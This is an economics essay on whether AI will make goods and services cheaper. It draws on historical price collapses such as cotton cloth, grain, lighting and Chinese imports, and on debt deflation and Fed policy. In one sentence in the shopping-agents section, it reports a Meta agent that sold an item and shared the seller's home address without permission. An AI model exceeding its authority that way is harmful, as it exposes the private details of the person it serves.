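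AI still explains only a small part of recent inflation. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimates that it added about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2007 and 2025, and that the effect has grown recently. For an average household, 0.2% of annual spending is about $160. Fuel costs and ageing grids also affect electricity prices, but any increase from data centres hurts poorer households most, because they spend a larger share of their budgets on power.

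The statistics may overstate the rise in software prices. O'Trakoun notes that they do not adjust these prices for quality, so if a company adds AI features to a program and charges more, the whole increase counts as inflation. Still, the higher price leaves a customer who only wanted the old spreadsheet poorer.

Highfill and Samuels find in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that industries that use AI heavily tend to charge their customers less, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, and AI may have spread fastest in industries where prices were already falling.

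Freelance work offers more direct evidence, though mostly about pay. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), studied writers and other freelancers exposed to AI on the online marketplace Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, these freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and their earnings fell by about 5%, which suggests clients were paying less per job. Translation agencies commonly pay less per word for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch, but their customers benefit only if the agencies lower their own prices.

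### Cheap goods promised, dearer goods delivered

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in October 2026 that this gap between promise and experience helps explain why Americans dislike AI. Neely (2026) summarises his argument in *AI was sold as a deflation machine*: people expected mass unemployment in exchange for very cheap goods, but almost everyone still has a job and things cost more, while the AI boom creates new billionaires. Neely adds that the burdens of a new technology arrive first and fall on particular places, whereas the benefits come later and are spread thinly.

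Thompson's argument explains public anger better than it predicts prices. Altman and Andreessen were describing an economy in which AI does much of the work, and a few years of data-centre construction can't show whether they were wrong. But the people paying higher prices now may not be the ones who gain later.

The economist Paul Krugman goes further in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), calling AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that does almost nothing for ordinary people. The economics writer Noah Smith replied in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026) that Krugman had ignored AI's benefits, including those to consumers. Smith recalls that in 1998 Krugman expected the internet to matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and cites later research that found large consumer gains from online shopping. He accepts that ordinary Americans could be getting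 more out of the AI boom than they are.

### Benefits that price indices miss

Economists try to value free products, such as basic chatbots, by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked American adults whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money. The sum varied from person to person, and the share who refused at each price shows how much users value the tools. The average user wanted $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. For 115 million adult users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year, or nearly $1,300 per American household.

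The typical user gains far less than the average. The median value was $3.40 a month in 2025 and $11.40 (about $137 a year) in 2026. Almost half of users would give up the tools for $3, but 12% would refuse even $400, according to figures presented by the economist Avinash Collis. That 12% accounts for about half or more of the $98 average. Most American adults were not in the user group.

Collis estimates that consumers received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024. He compares $97 billion of consumer surplus with about $7 billion of American revenue. That share is close to Nordhaus's result, but most people used free versions that year, and the estimate counts revenue instead of profit. AI companies could keep a larger share as more people pay.

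Surplus of this kind can greatly improve someone's life, for example by helping them understand a diagnosis or write a job application, but it is not money they can spend on other things.

### Shopping agents and pricing algorithms

AI could also lower prices by making buyers harder to overcharge. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at Wharton, argues that banks, insurers and phone companies profit from customers who can't be bothered to switch. He calls these businesses "inertial monopolies" (Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). An AI agent that compares offers, haggles and changes supplier for its owner would expose these companies to competition. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues likewise expect agents to sharply reduce the costs of searching and negotiating.

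Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that about 6 million loyal home and motor insurance customers had overpaid by £1.2 billion in 2018, or roughly £200 each. It later banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones, which helped people who would never have used an AI agent to find a better deal. An agent or a ban can remove an excessive margin only once. If a phone contract is priced at $80 a month and costs the company $50 to provide, an agent can save the customer at most $30 a month.

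More than 25 years ago, Siegel expected the internet to increase competition in the same way, and he admits the results were mixed. He blames the effort shoppers still had to make, which agents could remove. Agents also have to be trustworthy. Pringle mentions a Meta agent that sold an item in Toronto and shared the seller's home address without permission. An agent supplied by a company that makes its money from advertising may also have reasons not to recommend the cheapest deal.

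Sellers also have AI, and Yang and An warn that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between companies. Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Simple programs competing on price learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, although they could not communicate and had not been told to collude.

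Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them.

A shopping agent can't find a better deal if every seller's software holds the same high price. The problem already affects rent, the largest expense for many poor households. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing software cost tenants about $70 a month in buildings that used it. That is $840 a year, more than the $710 that the poorest fifth would save if the services in the narrow estimate halved in price. Some of the software used confidential data from competing landlords, so it was closer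 to ordinary price-fixing than to Calvano's experiment.

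## Who gained and who lost in earlier price collapses

Competition has sometimes passed almost all of a cost reduction on to buyers. Cotton cloth, grain, lighting, computing and imported consumer goods have all become much cheaper over the past 250 years. Buyers gained each time, but the people who had made their living from the more expensive product fared much better in some cases than in others.

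### Cotton cloth and the handloom weavers

A standard piece of British cotton cloth for printing cost 49 shillings in the early 1780s and less than 10 by the late 1820s, a fall of 80% after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*. Machines had made yarn much cheaper to spin, and from the 1820s power looms made it cheaper to weave. Innovators earned large profits at first, but competitors soon drove these down to an ordinary rate of return, so buyers got most of the gain. Many of those buyers were abroad, since cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by the mid-1810s.

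Cheap yarn at first greatly benefited weavers, who mostly worked at home on handlooms and suddenly had far more yarn to weave. At their peak, they earned two or three times as much as a labourer (Allen 2016, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*), but their pay then collapsed. The table combines Harley's multi-year average prices with pay and employment figures from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024). There were twelve pence in a shilling.

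| | Price of a piece of cloth, adjusted for the cost of living | Weaver's weekly pay | Number of handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 15.8 shillings (1806–10) | 240 pence | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 16.7 shillings (1816–20) | 99 pence | 240,000 |
| 1830 | 9.8 shillings (1826–30) | 75 pence | about 240,000 |

Around 1800, a weaver's weekly pay bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods such as flour, oatmeal and potatoes. By 1818–1825 it bought only 103 pounds. Weavers also bought cotton clothes, but clothing was a small part of people's spending. If it took up a tenth of a weaver's budget, an 80% fall in its price would have saved the weaver 8% of that budget.

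The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame, can't explain the whole collapse. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. On Allen's figures, each was then about as fast as a good hand weaver, so even with much longer factory hours they probably did no more than a tenth of the country's weaving. Harley points instead to the many people who had moved into weaving for its high pay, and to the Napoleonic Wars, which disrupted exports. Many of the newcomers were former spinners who had lost their work to machines. Power looms then made recovery impossible. Britain had 100,000 of them by 1833, and by the mid-1820s a boy minding two could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

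Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity helped bring the power loom into use. The first commercially successful loom, patented in 1803, was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver, but it covered its costs because hand weavers were so expensive. If weavers had earned a labourer's wage, the loom would have had to be nearly twice as fast to be worth installing, and looms did not reach that speed until 1822. In Ulster, where wages were much lower, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s.

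Weavers had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper. Many men also hated the idea of factory discipline. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. Wage growth elsewhere offered little compensation at first. Acemoglu and Johnson find that average real wages barely rose before the 1820s or 1830s, although they acknowledge that wages look better under another price index.

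The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister George Rose proposed a minimum rate of pay for cotton weavers in 1808, then withdrew it after other members argued that employers would dismiss workers. One of those members, Davies Giddy, said that wages had previously been too high and had drawn too many people into the trade. The government opposed a similar bill in 1835, and it did not proceed.

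The MPs who opposed a minimum wage had a point, because it would have made handwoven cloth more expensive and sent more orders to the power looms. That objection did not apply to giving the weavers money. In the 1835 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, an MP named Gillon noted that Parliament had just provided £20 million for West Indian slaveowners, the payment that Tabarrok cites as a precedent for compensation. Gillon offered to support the same sum for the weavers, whose only protection so far, he said, was "leave to starve as best they might". Parliament did not grant the money, which would have come to £25 for each of the 800,000 people said to live by weaving, or about a year and a half of a weaver's pay.

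Weavers in India lost their livelihoods too, and had even less influence. John Bowring, another MP, told the House that American purchases of Indian cotton cloth had fallen from nearly 800,000 pieces in 1800 to fewer than 4,000 in 1830. He said many weavers around Dacca had died of hunger, and most of the rest had turned to farming.

### Cheap grain and the landowners

Bowring wanted to make food cheaper for British weavers by repealing the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept out foreign grain. Parliament repealed them in 1846. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimate the effects using a model of the British economy in 1841. They use a model because the Irish famine and a financial crisis in 1847 disrupted grain prices, which makes the effect of repeal hard to see in the actual figures.

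Repeal of the Corn Laws removed a tariff of about 28% on imported grain, but the average price of grain in the model falls by only 4% or 5%. This is because most grain was home-grown, and foreign suppliers charged more when Britain bought more. Landowners lose 3% to 5% of their income, while wages and returns on capital rise by about 1%. The richest tenth of the population, who received 89% of all land rents, are 1.4% worse off. Everyone else, who spent about 70% of their money on food, is 0.3% to 0.6% better off.

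The country as a whole gained nothing, because it had to pay more for its imports and accept less for its exports. Repeal was therefore almost pure redistribution, and lower prices did roughly what a small tax on landowners could have done. Someone in the weavers' position, who had lost more than half of their earnings, would have gained at most about 0.6%, which was much too little to help.

A far larger fall in grain prices came after 1870, when railways and steamships brought wheat from the American prairies to Europe. The price of British wheat fell from about 59 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kilograms) in 1873 to 23 shillings in 1894. Part of that drop came from a general fall in prices, which also made farmers' debts harder to repay.

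*The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (O'Rourke, 1997) finds that cheap grain lowered rents all over Europe, but raised real wages in Britain and lowered them elsewhere. Wages moved differently mainly because the share of workers in farming varied between countries. Less than a quarter of British workers farmed by 1870, so most people gained more from cheap bread than they lost from weaker demand for farm labour. In France, where about half of all workers farmed, displaced farm workers were numerous enough to pull down wages in other jobs.

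Owners of land suited to grain lost the most. Irwin and Chepeliev report that in O'Rourke's model, a 29% fall in the price of cereals cuts British grain rents by 38% but raises pasture rents by 14%. British real wages rise by 3% to 6%. The fall in grain rents is the opposite of Ricardo's prediction that a growing population would enrich landowners. It happened because transport had brought a vast amount of new farmland within reach of European cities. Making AI services cheaper does not add land in this way.

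Germany introduced new grain tariffs in 1879 and France followed in the 1880s. The tariffs protected landowners' rents at the expense of people who bought bread. Britain continued to let grain in freely and appointed royal commissions to investigate the distress of its farmers. Denmark also let grain in freely, and its farmers fed the cheap imports to cows and pigs, then sold butter and bacon to the British. They could do this because they owned land and animals that were still useful when the price of grain fell. The handloom weavers' main asset was their skill, which the power loom made nearly worthless.

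### Light and computing power

The price of light has fallen much further than that of cloth or grain, and caused far less distress. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus calculated how long an average worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, slightly more light than a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. It took more than five hours in 1800, using tallow candles, and less than half a second in 1992, using a compact fluorescent bulb.

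People responded by using far more light. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) estimates that light in Britain in 2000 cost a three-thousandth of its real price in 1800, and that the average person used 6,500 times as much. Real spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled, so the lighting trade as a whole did not shrink, even though individual products disappeared.

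When the price of light fell, the losers were people such as whalers, candlemakers and lamplighters. None of these groups was a large part of the workforce, and the changes came in stages over two centuries. Industries had time to grow around whale oil, gas, kerosene and electricity before something cheaper arrived. Most workers benefited from cheaper light, which also let them read, study or work after dark.

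Computing became cheaper still. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. Cheap arithmetic itself eliminated relatively few jobs, because few people had made a living purely from it. More jobs disappeared because companies could use cheap computers to replace other kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson cite evidence that since 1980, automation has lowered the real wages of many Americans whose tasks it took over. These losses are easy to miss in a history of the computer industry because they happened in the offices and factories that bought computers.

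Automatic telephone exchanges show how such losses can differ by age. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), studied American cities that replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. After a city switched, young women entering the workforce found other jobs, such as secretarial work, and were about as likely to be employed as before. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. This supports Tabarrok's point that an occupation can shrink as young people choose other careers, but that adjustment does not help people already working in the occupation.

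### Chinese imports

Between 2000 and 2007, American clothing prices fell by about 8% while consumer prices overall rose by 20%, making clothes roughly a quarter cheaper relative to everything else. Imports from China were a major reason. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager, in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (2019), found that a product's consumer price fell by about 1.9% when China's share of the American market for it rose by one percentage point. Much of the fall came from American producers, who accepted lower profit margins to compete. Prices fell more for products bought mostly by poorer households.

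In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the places in the United States that had made these products, comparing local areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. Hard-hit areas also had higher unemployment and lower wages, including outside manufacturing. Their follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), found that the damage was still visible in 2019, almost a decade after import growth had levelled off.

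Many displaced workers stayed where they were, though economists had expected them to move to where the jobs were. When the factory closes in a North Carolina furniture town, a worker there may own a house that nobody wants to buy, and the local restaurants and shops lose customers too.

Jaravel and Sager estimate that consumers gained about $400,000 for each job lost, many times what a factory worker earned in a year. Consumers could therefore have compensated the workers very generously and still been better off, but the workers received little. For every $1,000 per worker of additional Chinese imports, Autor and colleagues estimated that wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while government transfers rose by only $58 per person. Of that $58, 23 cents came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, and more than $8 came from disability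 benefits.

In *Measuring the Unequal Gains from Trade* (2016), Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal estimated that ending all international trade would reduce real incomes by an average of 63% for people near the bottom of the income distribution and 28% for people near the top, across 40 countries. Poorer people would lose more because they spend a larger share of their income on heavily traded goods, such as food and clothing, and a smaller share on services.

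However, this estimate considers people only as buyers, so it leaves out differences in how trade affects their pay. In *The Distributional Effects of Trade* (2021), Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel also found that imports make up about the same share of spending for rich and poor Americans when they counted imported parts and materials. It is safer to conclude that cheap imports helped poor consumers than that cheap imports helped the poor more than everyone else.

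### The argument over Walmart

Jason Furman, an economist who later chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made the best-known case that low prices help the poor. In *Wal-Mart: A Progressive Success Story* (2005), he argued that Walmart had greatly helped families on low and middle incomes. He cited an estimate that it saved American consumers $263 billion in 2004, or $2,329 per household, and research showing that its groceries were 8% to 27% cheaper than those of large supermarkets. Poor families gained most relative to their income because they spend a larger share of it on food.

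Critics said that Walmart pushed down wages in retail. Furman doubted this, but pointed out that even a critical estimate put the loss at about $4.7 billion a year, less than 2% of the estimated savings. He thought that if Walmart's employees needed public health insurance or tax credits for low-paid workers, those programmes were working as intended. So he wanted low prices alongside transfers and did not expect shops to replace the safety net.

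Jared Bernstein, Josh Bivens and Arindrajit Dube replied in *Wrestling with Wal-Mart* (2006) that the $263 billion figure, which came from a study Walmart had commissioned, was implausibly large. They also rejected the idea that shoppers had to choose between low prices and decent pay. They calculated that Walmart could have paid each ordinary employee about $2,000 more a year without raising prices if it had accepted its 1997 profit margin. The critics had the stronger argument about pay, because most of Walmart's savings came from efficient logistics and hard bargaining with suppliers, which did not depend on low pay in its shops.

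Later evidence is less favourable to Furman. In a 2024 working paper, Lukas Lehner, Zachary Parolin, Clemente Pignatti and Rafael Pintro Schmitt followed households for ten years after a Walmart Supercenter opened nearby. Their incomes ended up about 6% lower than those of similar households elsewhere, a loss larger than most estimates of what they saved on shopping. Walmart may have chosen places that were already likely to do badly, and this is hard to rule out completely. But Furman counted only retail wages, and a large discount store can also take business from local suppliers and leave workers with fewer employers to choose from. A family 200 miles away could avoid all these losses and still get lower prices as competing shops responded to Walmart.

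### Thin gains and concentrated losses

Each buyer of cheap cloth or Chinese furniture gained a little, while a weaver or furniture worker could lose most of their livelihood. The losers therefore had more reason to organise, but this did not guarantee them help. European landowners had enough political power to get tariffs. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and the weavers got only two parliamentary committees and a royal commission.

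The benefits also outlasted the losses, so the long-run record looks better than the changes felt at the time. People still wear cheap cotton clothes, while the weavers who lost their jobs to the power loom are long dead. Growing demand can eventually create new work even in the same trade. According to Bessen, an American weaver in 1902 produced more than 25 times as much cloth per hour as one a century earlier. Yet American mills employed many more weavers, because people bought so much more cloth when it became cheaper. But a British weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been over 50 before average wages clearly began to rise.

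The number of people who lose matters as much as the size of each person's loss. Suppose 100 households each earn and spend $1,000 a week, and ten of them provide a service that takes up a tenth of everyone's spending. If a machine makes the service free, ninety households save $100 each and ten lose their whole income. The ten can look for work in the trades of the other ninety. If machines instead make free the services that take up 60% of spending, forty households save $600 each, but sixty lose their whole income and all have to look for work in the trades of the remaining forty.

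Cheap lighting resembled the first situation. AI could come closer to the second, because it can write, calculate, plan and advise in many occupations at once. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, but the services that AI might make cheaper account for only 11% of the middle fifth's budget, even on the broad estimate.

The two figures differ so much partly because people rarely buy office work directly. The pay of a supermarket's accountants, buyers and managers is included in the price of its bread, and the pay of a hospital's administrators is included in insurance premiums. If AI replaced these workers, most of the savings would have to reach households as slightly lower prices for almost everything. Each reduction would be small, but together they could be worth much more to a household than cheap cloth was to a weaver, as long as competition made firms pass them on.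 People who lost office jobs would still feel the loss of pay far more than the lower prices.

They would also have fewer other jobs to move into. When machines took over spinning, many spinners became weavers, and that worked until weaving became overcrowded and then mechanised. Electricians and builders, whose pay rises by a third in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would be in much the same position as handloom weavers in 1800. Laid-off office workers would retrain and compete with them, and the high wages in these trades would make it more profitable to develop even fairly clumsy robots to do the work.

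Automating work like wiring an old house may take a long time, since it is harder to automate than weaving plain cloth. The power loom took about thirty years after its first commercial use to overwhelm the hand weavers, and most of them still couldn't leave the trade in time. Companies can adopt new software much faster than they can build mills, but retraining a 50-year-old takes as long as it ever did.

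Unlike the weavers, today's office workers can vote, many have savings, and those in rich countries already have unemployment insurance and public pensions. They could use their political power to demand transfers or, as the landowners of France and Germany did, protection. If doctors and lawyers persuade legislators to keep AI out of their professions, their incomes will hold up, and their patients and clients will keep paying for those incomes.

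## What falling prices do to people who owe money

Many office workers who could lose pay to AI have mortgages, car loans or student debt. Loan payments are normally fixed in dollars, so they don't fall when other prices do.

Suppose a household earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it on a loan, which is 30% of its income. If its pay falls by 20%, to $4,000, the same payment takes 37.5%. The household used to have $3,500 for everything else and now has $2,500, so other prices would have to fall by almost 29% before it could buy the same things again. A household without a loan would need a fall of only 20%. For any household that keeps buying the same things,

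price fall needed = pay cut ÷ (1 − share of income that goes on debt)

If the bookkeeper whose pay halved had a loan of this size, the price of everything else would have to fall by 71%.

### Fisher's debt deflation

In the early 1930s, falling prices and heavy debts made each other worse. The American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), described the process in nine steps, starting from an economy in which people owe too much:

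1. Borrowers or lenders take fright, and borrowers sell property and goods in a hurry to pay off their debts.
2. Bank deposits shrink as people repay bank loans, and the remaining money changes hands more slowly.
3. Prices fall.
4. The net worth of businesses falls even further, because their assets lose value while their debts do not, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall.
6. Firms that are losing money cut production and lay off workers.
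7. People lose confidence.
8. They hoard money, which slows spending again.
9. Interest rates fall in money terms but rise in real terms. A loan at 3% has a real cost of about 14% if prices drop by 10% a year.

Fisher stressed that the steps overlap and repeat. Most importantly, falling prices increase the real burden of the debts that remain. Fisher called this the great paradox of depressions: "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." One person who sells a house to repay a loan owes less afterwards, but when everybody sells at once, prices can fall faster than debts do.

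By Irving Fisher's figures, Americans reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and March 1933, but the value of a dollar, measured in goods, rose by about 75%. Measured in goods, they therefore owed about 40% more than they had in 1929 (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

Fisher used wholesale prices, which had fallen much further than prices in shops. Measured against consumer prices, which fell by about a quarter, real debt rose by only 7%. But people repay debts out of income, and total American income in dollars fell by about 45% between 1929 and 1933, so debts grew by almost half relative to income. A US Commerce Department survey of 22 cities found that about 44% of homeowners with a first mortgage were in default at the start of 1934.

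Fisher thought that deflation and heavy debt each did much less harm alone than together. His remedy was "reflation", raising prices back to where they were when people borrowed. He credited President Roosevelt with starting the recovery this way in 1933.

### Falling prices with steady incomes

The monetary economist George Selgin thinks the Depression made economists too afraid of falling prices. In *Less Than Zero* (Institute of Economic Affairs, 1997), a short book, he proposed a "productivity norm", under which the central bank would keep total spending steady and let prices fall as productivity rose. Average money incomes would not fall, and people would grow richer because their money bought more. American productivity grew by about 2% a year between 1948 and 1976, so prices would have roughly halved under this rule, according to Selgin's text on the Mises Institute website, whereas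 they in fact nearly tripled.

Selgin also thinks that preventing such a fall in prices is harmful. As Jang explains Selgin's argument, the central bank has to create new money, which flows into credit markets and makes borrowing too cheap. Businesses then start projects that fail when interest rates return to normal.

If productivity rises by 2% and prices fall by 2%, a borrower on an average income earns as much money as before, so fixed loan payments take the same share of it and the rest buys more. The lender gains too, because each repayment buys more. If the central bank had kept prices stable, money incomes would have risen by 2% and the borrower would have kept the whole gain.

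Selgin does not think this gives borrowers a reason to complain. In a passage quoted in Anti-Dismal's *Selgin writes* (2009), he argues that they would have agreed to the same loan if everyone had expected prices to fall. Faster growth pushes real interest rates up, which can offset the lower interest that lenders should accept when they expect falling prices. The economist Basil Halperin explains in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that people who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save this year, so savings become scarcer and cost more to borrow.

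Suppose lenders want a real return of 3% when incomes are flat, and 5% when everyone expects incomes to grow by 2%. If prices fall by 2%, a loan at 3% gives them a real return of about 5%, so they can keep charging 3%. The effects of falling prices and higher expected growth cancel exactly only if real interest rates rise one for one with growth, which they may not do.

The productivity norm also makes lenders share losses, because prices rise when a disaster makes the economy less productive. In *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* (The Money Illusion), Scott Sumner, another economist who favours steady growth in spending, imagines an asteroid devastating the United States. If the central bank kept prices stable, bondholders would keep their purchasing power while everybody else worked in the ruins to support them. Sumner adds that the norm doesn't have to produce deflation. If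 the central bank aimed for money wages to grow by 2% a year, prices would stay about flat on average.

Beckworth's proposal for an AI boom follows similar logic. In it, output grows by 6% a year, total spending grows by 4% and prices fall by about 2%. The table shows how the household with the $1,500 loan payment would fare after five years, compared with one that started on the same income but with no loan. It assumes the population does not grow.

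| Pay after five years | Loan payment as a share of pay | Change in what the household can buy after paying the loan | Change for a household without a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has grown by 4% a year | 25% | +45% | +35% |
| Unchanged | 30% | +11% | +11% |
| 20% lower | 37.5% | −21% | −11% |
| 50% lower | 60% | −68% | −45% |

When prices fall, a borrower whose pay keeps up with the average is safe, and even one whose pay stays flat is better off. But debt makes a loss of pay much more painful, and a central bank that steadies total spending can't control who receives that money.

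### American farmers from 1873 to 1896

Americans seem to have done fairly well on average during the best-known long deflation before the Depression. Jang, following Selgin, reports that American prices fell by nearly 30% between 1873 and 1896 while output and real wages rose. That is a fall of only about 1.5% a year. Output more than doubled, although the population also grew by about two-thirds.

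Farmers with debts fared much worse. Wheat sold for roughly a dollar a bushel in the early 1870s and 50 cents in the mid-1890s. To repay $1,000, a farmer would have had to sell 1,000 bushels at the first price and 2,000 at the second.

Few farmers held the same loan for twenty years. Mortgages commonly ran for about five years, during which overall prices fell by only about 7%, and farmers could often renew at a lower interest rate. Their bigger problem was that wheat and cotton became cheap relative to other goods as new farmland opened up. A Kansas farmer was therefore less like Selgin's average borrower than like someone today who has a mortgage and sells a service that AI is making cheap.

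The 1890 census found that about 28% of owner-occupied American farms had a mortgage. In Kansas more than half did, and the state became a stronghold of the People's Party, or Populists. In 1892 the party called for the unlimited coinage of silver, which would have expanded the money supply and raised prices, and for an income tax with higher rates for the rich. Its presidential candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5% of the vote. Congress passed a 2% tax on high incomes in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year.

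In 1896 the Democrats took up the silver cause, and their candidate, William Jennings Bryan, told supporters that creditors must not crucify mankind "upon a cross of gold". He lost, but prices then rose anyway, largely because of new gold from South Africa and elsewhere. Two decades of falling prices had not ended debtors' demand for redistribution, which they wanted from lenders through inflation and from the rich through taxes.

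### Is deflation usually bad for growth?

*Deflation and Depression: Is There an Empirical Link?* (Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, 2004) divides more than a century of data from 17 countries into five-year periods. It counts a period as a deflation if prices fell on average, and as a depression if output fell on average.

"Deflation and Depression: Is There an Empirical Link?" found almost no link between the two outside the 1930s. Between 1929 and 1934, all 16 countries with data had deflation, and eight of them had a depression. In the rest of the data, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression, and 21 of 29 depressions came without deflation.

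These averages combine price falls with very different causes. In *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), Michael Bordo, John Landon-Lane and Angela Redish tried to separate the causes for the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913. They used a statistical model to divide changes in prices and output into the effects of supply, the quantity of gold money, and other changes in demand. Growing supply and a shortage of gold both pushed prices down in the late nineteenth century, but the gold shortage had only a small effect on output. They concluded that this deflation was mostly good.

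The Bank for International Settlements study by Claudio Borio and three colleagues also covered house prices, share prices and debt. It compared growth before and after prices peaked. Falling property prices were more closely linked to slow growth than falling consumer prices were, especially after the Second World War. The study found no sign that heavy debts made falling consumer prices more harmful, which counts against Fisher. But falling house prices did more damage where households and businesses owed a lot.

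If someone has borrowed $400,000 to buy a $500,000 house, the house is still good security for the loan when legal advice and tutoring get cheaper. But if the price of the house falls by 30%, the owner owes $50,000 more than it is worth and may be unable to sell or refinance. AI could cause such a fall in a city where many highly paid office workers lost their jobs, even if the national price level never fell.

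These studies are weaker evidence about a future deflation than they appear. A five-year average can hide a sharp recession followed by a recovery. Most deflations since 1945 have been too mild and brief to show how years of falling prices affect heavily indebted people. Old price data are also unreliable. If historians mistake some years of inflation for deflation and vice versa, inflationary and deflationary years look more alike than they were. In *Is Deflation Costly After All?* (2020), Daniel Kaufmann corrected for such errors in nineteenth-century American data and found that economic activity was weaker during deflations.

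The studies also measure output instead of what happened to borrowers. A country's output could have grown steadily while its farmers lost their land, as some did in Kansas.

### What a 2% inflation target does

No major central bank follows Selgin's rule. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, so it would offset a fall in the price of one group of services by letting other prices rise faster. Suppose AI services make up 10% of the price index and their price falls by 20% in a year. That pulls the index down by 2 percentage points. For the index to rise by 2%, all other prices have to rise by about 4.4%:

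0.1 × (−20%) + 0.9 × 4.4% ≈ 2%

The services count for less in the index as they get cheaper. If people keep buying the same basket and the services get 20% cheaper every year, other prices have to rise by 3.9% in the second year and 2.9% in the fifth.

Most people with existing fixed-rate loans would prefer 2% inflation to falling prices, because money wages would generally rise faster and their loans would shrink relative to their pay. In Beckworth's example, total spending would have to grow by about 8% a year instead of 4% to produce 2% inflation. After five years, the average household's $1,500 payment would take 20% of its income instead of 25%.

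People whose incomes did not keep up would face a 4.4% rise in rent and food prices. Even an income linked to the price index might not fully protect them. On the narrow estimate used earlier, the poorest fifth of American households spend about 4% of their budgets on services that AI could make cheaper, so their cost of living would rise by about 3.5%. A pension or benefit that rose by 2% would buy less of what they need.

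Halperin has a different objection to the inflation target. He imagines a town with 100 firms, one of which finds a cheaper way to make its product. If the central bank wants the average price to stay the same, that firm has to cut its price and the other 99 have to raise theirs. All 100 then have to pay for new price tags and spend time deciding what to charge. If the central bank keeps total spending steady instead, only the first firm has to change its price. Halperin thinks this is a good reason to let the average price fall, but someone deep in debt will care more about whether their pay will cover the mortgage.

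### The 2026 argument over AI and interest rates

American borrowers face inflation, and Fed officials are debating whether AI will bring it down. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in late May 2026, thinks productivity gains from AI will push inflation towards 2%, according to Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026). That would let the economy grow faster without higher interest rates, and perhaps with lower ones. He has called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", as quoted in GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

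Few academic economists expect so much so soon. In a Financial Times and University of Chicago survey of 45 of them, reported by GlobeSt, only 13% thought AI would lower inflation by more than 0.2 percentage points, while 58% expected an effect of 0.2 points or less.

In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Paul Krugman opposes cutting rates on the grounds that the productivity gains from AI are still speculative, while spending on data centres is already raising prices. He notes that the price of memory chips had roughly tripled. Recent productivity data support his caution. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calculates that output per hour grew by about 2% in the year to mid-2026, only slightly faster than its long-term trend.

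Krugman also argues that a real productivity boom would probably require higher interest rates, because businesses would want to borrow so much to invest. Warsh's supporters often cite Alan Greenspan, who led the Fed during the 1990s technology boom, but Krugman says Greenspan mostly refrained from raising rates and made only one emergency cut.

The comparison may also favour higher rates because businesses and investors already expect productivity gains from AI and are spending in anticipation of them, whereas Greenspan noticed the earlier productivity gains before most people did. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes this contrast in its account of the case made by Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee.

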